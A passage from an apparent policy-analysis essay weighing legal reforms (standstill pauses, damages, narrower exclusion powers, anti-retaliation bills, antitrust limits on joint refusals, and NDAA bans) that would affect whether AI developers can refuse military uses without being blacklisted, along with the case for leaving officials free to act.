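The European Union's standstill rule grew out of an Austrian contract for motorway data systems. In 1996 the government chose a supplier and signed the contract the same day, and the losing bidders learned of it from the press. In *Alcatel Austria* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that bidders must have a chance to overturn such a decision before the authority signs. EU law now requires the authority to wait at least ten days after notifying bidders electronically. If a bidder brings a challenge in that time, the authority cannot sign until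 the reviewing body has ruled, at least on interim relief. The standstill does not apply if only one company bid, or if extreme urgency allowed the authority to skip a public tender. Member states can also exempt a contract from the rules to protect essential security interests.

Neither pause would have protected Anthropic, which needed to stop a ban rather than a rival's contract. A European developer would not be in a much better position. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence, so a company that refused a military use there would have to rely on its contract.

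Congress could extend the idea by delaying every supply-chain exclusion for 100 days while a court considers it. In the example, the company would then hold out. In the same model, the government's expected gain from the penalty would fall from $157 million to $134 million. That is less than the $140 million it expects to lose from a defeat in court, so it might not carry out the threat.

A dangerous supplier would also get the 100 days, so any such law would need an emergency override, which officials may use freely. Hegseth declared an urgent need to exclude Anthropic while the Department planned to keep using Claude for months. Unless a court could review the claim of urgency within days, the pause would not protect any supplier that officials were determined to punish.

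### Paying for unlawful penalties

Congress could also waive sovereign immunity so that companies could recover profits lost to an unlawful exclusion. American law currently allows very little such recovery. A bidder that wins a case over a contract award can recover what it spent preparing its bid, but not the profit it lost. EU law requires member states to make damages available to companies harmed by a breach of the purchasing rules.

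In the example, repaying half the company's losses also raises the government's expected cost of losing from $140 million to $385 million. Officials might not notice the increase, because most awards against the United States are paid from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, and the agency at fault may pay nothing. In the No FEAR Act of 2002, Congress made agencies reimburse the fund for awards in discrimination and whistleblower cases, and it could do the same for awards to these companies.

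The losses would be hard to prove. As the rulings stand, three of the measures against Anthropic were unlawful and one was lawful, and a customer who left in March may have been reacting to all four. The awards could also be very large. Congress could cap them, but the company in the example would still give in if the cap were less than about 35% of its losses.

Paying the winner's legal fees would cost the public much less. The smallest suppliers already qualify, so lifting the size limits would mainly help mid-sized ones. It would make little difference to a company losing $100 million a month.

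### A narrower power to exclude

Congress could limit section 4713 to adversaries, as section 3252 is, or to acts of deception, which is how Judge Henderson already reads it. Either change would improve the chance that a supplier open about its restrictions wins in court. In the example, raising that chance by ten percentage points helps more than a 100-day pause. A real developer might gain more than ten points, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling left little chance of winning for a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

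The Department would lose a quick way to remove an honest supplier's unreliable product from its contractors' work. It could still specify what software in its systems has to do and reject anything that fails. This is slower, but it doesn't label the supplier a threat to the country.

Another approach is to ban retaliation directly. On 4 March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the renewal of the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in situations that could harm US citizens. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16. In a speech his office published in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026),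 Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon could ignore a company's safeguards or buy from someone else, and objected only to punishment. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, answered that defence purchasing will always involve uses that somebody dislikes, and that this does not make the government retaliatory.

The vote followed party lines, but unease about the designation was wider. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* quoted Representative Mast, who wanted Anthropic and every other American AI company "in our toolbox". It also reported an objection from the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Google, Nvidia and Amazon. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made the same distinction as Liccardo between declining to contract with a company and blacklisting it across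 the government.

Under a ban on retaliation, judges would still have to determine why officials acted, and two courts have already reached different conclusions about that in Anthropic's case. Officials would also keep their other powers. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes how the government used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and how the company then withdrew both models from all users. That order may have been unrelated to the usage limits. But a company deciding whether to resist has to consider every power officials could use against it, so Congress would have to amend many statutes to reassure it.

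### Exit terms and customers

Companies can change some of these quantities themselves. A contract could settle in advance what happens if the two sides have a serious disagreement. The supplier might promise to keep the installed model running, unchanged, for six months, and the government might promise to do no more than replace it. Commanders would then have less reason to fear a sudden withdrawal, so the government would gain less from an exclusion. If the Department imposed one anyway, the supplier could point to the clause as a less intrusive measure, although the D.C. Circuit's acceptance of "a clean break" suggests this might not be enough.

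The contract could also set the damages for breaking that promise, so the company would not have to prove its lost profits. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. Officials cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so the Department would have to set the sum aside at the start. The Department has little reason to agree to that because it has eight other suppliers.

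Private customers may be easier to persuade. A supplier could charge less to customers who agree to stay for 90 days after a designation, unless the law requires them to leave sooner. This would reduce losses in the first days, which a court can do least about. The discount might have to be large, because after February Anthropic's customers were asking for the right to leave at any time.

A company can also limit the share of its income that depends on the military, but this means giving up sales, and a maker of specialised military software can't do it at all. The armed forces would also lose something if the best developers limited their business with them.

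### Suppliers acting together

If the leading developers agreed to refuse the same uses, none of them could take another's contract by giving in to the government. But the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell can be such an agreement.

In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts stopped taking new cases to make the city raise their fees, which it soon did. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal. Eight years earlier, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, it had protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding equal treatment. The Court distinguished the two cases because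 the lawyers stood to profit from their boycott.

Like the Mississippi residents, developers that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance would not be asking for more money. But they would still be competitors agreeing on terms of sale, and a concern for safety does not excuse that by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

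Developers can coordinate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. Each can publish its own limits without any agreement, and companies may generally lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object to a joint standard, though an administration that opposes the limits is unlikely to give a favorable answer. The Defense Production Act gives some antitrust protection to voluntary agreements between companies, but only when the government sponsors them.

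### Limits for every supplier

Congress could instead forbid the disputed uses outright. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude them, and no rival could win business by allowing them. The contracts that OpenAI and Google signed would also become stricter, because both rely heavily on existing law.

Several senators introduced bills in 2026 to limit the military's use of AI. The dispute with Anthropic prompted one by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Their bill would require human oversight and a manual override until AI systems reach a set level of reliability, and would ban the military from using AI for mass surveillance inside the United States. Elissa Slotkin's bill consists almost entirely of bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, track people in the United States, or apply lethal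 force without human judgment. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go further on weapons. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Congress would have to approve each autonomous weapon by name, except for those in a few permitted groups, such as systems that intercept missiles.

How much these proposals would help depends mostly on their exceptions. As Just Security explains, Slotkin's proposal would let the Secretary waive the rule on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person. Coons and Reed's proposal would exempt weapons that the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, as long as people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object.

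In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules based largely on the Coons–Reed bill into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. The committee voted 18 to nine to send the draft to the full Senate (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bans cover nuclear launches, lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

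The House's version is weaker. It would give the Department a year to update its own policy on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, which appears to be the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. The Senate's bans will bind the Department only if they are in the version that becomes law.

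Even the Senate draft would not cover everything Anthropic refused. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft takes its standard of human judgment from the Department's existing directive, which has never clearly defined it, though the draft does specify some of what it requires, such as a way for operators to intervene. A developer that rejects lethal autonomous warfare altogether would still be refusing something lawful. On surveillance, the draft is less specific than several of the rival bills.

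The two commentaries also differ on how firm the ban on lethal force would be. Just Security calls the ban stronger than Slotkin's because it has no waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the directive has a waiver for urgent military need, and that the draft does not make clear whether that waiver would survive. A statute would at least be harder to change than the directive, which the President told Hegseth in June to revise within 90 days.

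Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a bipartisan Senate bill in October would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. More reporting might ease the Department's fear of hidden changes to a model, which is one of the reasons for excluding a supplier.

### The case for leaving officials free to act

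The government sometimes has to respond to a threat before a court can hold a hearing. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers, whom the United States later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, an American company. The government told civilian agencies to disconnect the software at once. SolarWinds had meant no harm, so a law aimed only at hostile suppliers would not have covered it, and a 100-day pause would have left the hackers in the agencies' networks.

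Judges are also badly placed to second-guess such decisions. They work from a written record, often months later, and few can tell how a model's refusal would affect an operation. If they wrongly suspend an exclusion, soldiers may die, and no later judgment can undo that. An automatic pause is worse, because a supplier with a hopeless case could get it just by suing.

The objection from democratic control is more fundamental. In the America First Policy Institute's statement, Thayer argues that officials who answer to the voters should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". A company may criticise the government and decline its business, he argues, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the institute adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology,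 or to set conditions on its use, creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. One example is the government's worry about what Anthropic might train into future versions of Claude.

If this is right, it is a mistake to make such promises easier to keep at all. Many people who like Anthropic's two limits would be alarmed if a developer refused to help defend an ally, or to support a war that its staff opposed. A law that protects one promise from government pressure would also protect promises to refuse in those cases. Compensating developers would make taxpayers fund their resistance, and the prospect of a huge award might make an official hesitate to act on a real danger.

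### Which reforms survive that case

The democratic argument is about who decides how the country fights, and it does not require that officials be able to punish a company for refusing. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but a company is not really free to decline if officials can ruin it for doing so. The argument is stronger when there is only one supplier, as there was on the classified networks in early 2026, because a refusal then keeps the military from doing something lawful. A second supplier or an agreed handover deals with that problem more directly than blacklisting.

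Limits passed by Congress fit the democratic argument best, since its members are elected too. Joint commitments fit it worst, because an agreement among all the leading developers could deny the military a lawful capability without anyone having voted on it.

Urgency justifies acting before a hearing, but not delaying the hearing for three months. The SolarWinds order applied to a product, not to everyone who did business with the company. The government moved more slowly against Kaspersky, whose software helped prompt the 2018 law. In September 2017 it gave agencies 90 days before they had to start removing the software, and invited the company to reply in writing during that time. A rule that ended urgent exclusions after 30 days unless a hearing had been held would not have hindered either response.

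A general 100-day pause is much harder to defend because it would take effect before anyone had checked how serious the danger was. Congress could limit the pause to measures that reach beyond the government's own systems and the work contractors do on them. This narrower pause would have blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings from the first day and left the Department free to remove Claude. Narrowing the definition of supply-chain risk is also defensible if the Department can still act at once against a compromised product, whoever made it.

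Compensation answers the objections about speed and expertise better than a pause does. Officials could act immediately, and a judge would decide only afterwards whether they had broken the law. A cap on payments would reduce the risk of making officials too cautious, as would excluding lost profits from the government's own contracts, which it is entitled to end. But Congress has shown little interest in protecting suppliers. The six Senate bills that Just Security compares mainly regulate how the military uses AI, and the one amendment aimed at retaliation failed in committee even though it would not have required the government to pay anyone.
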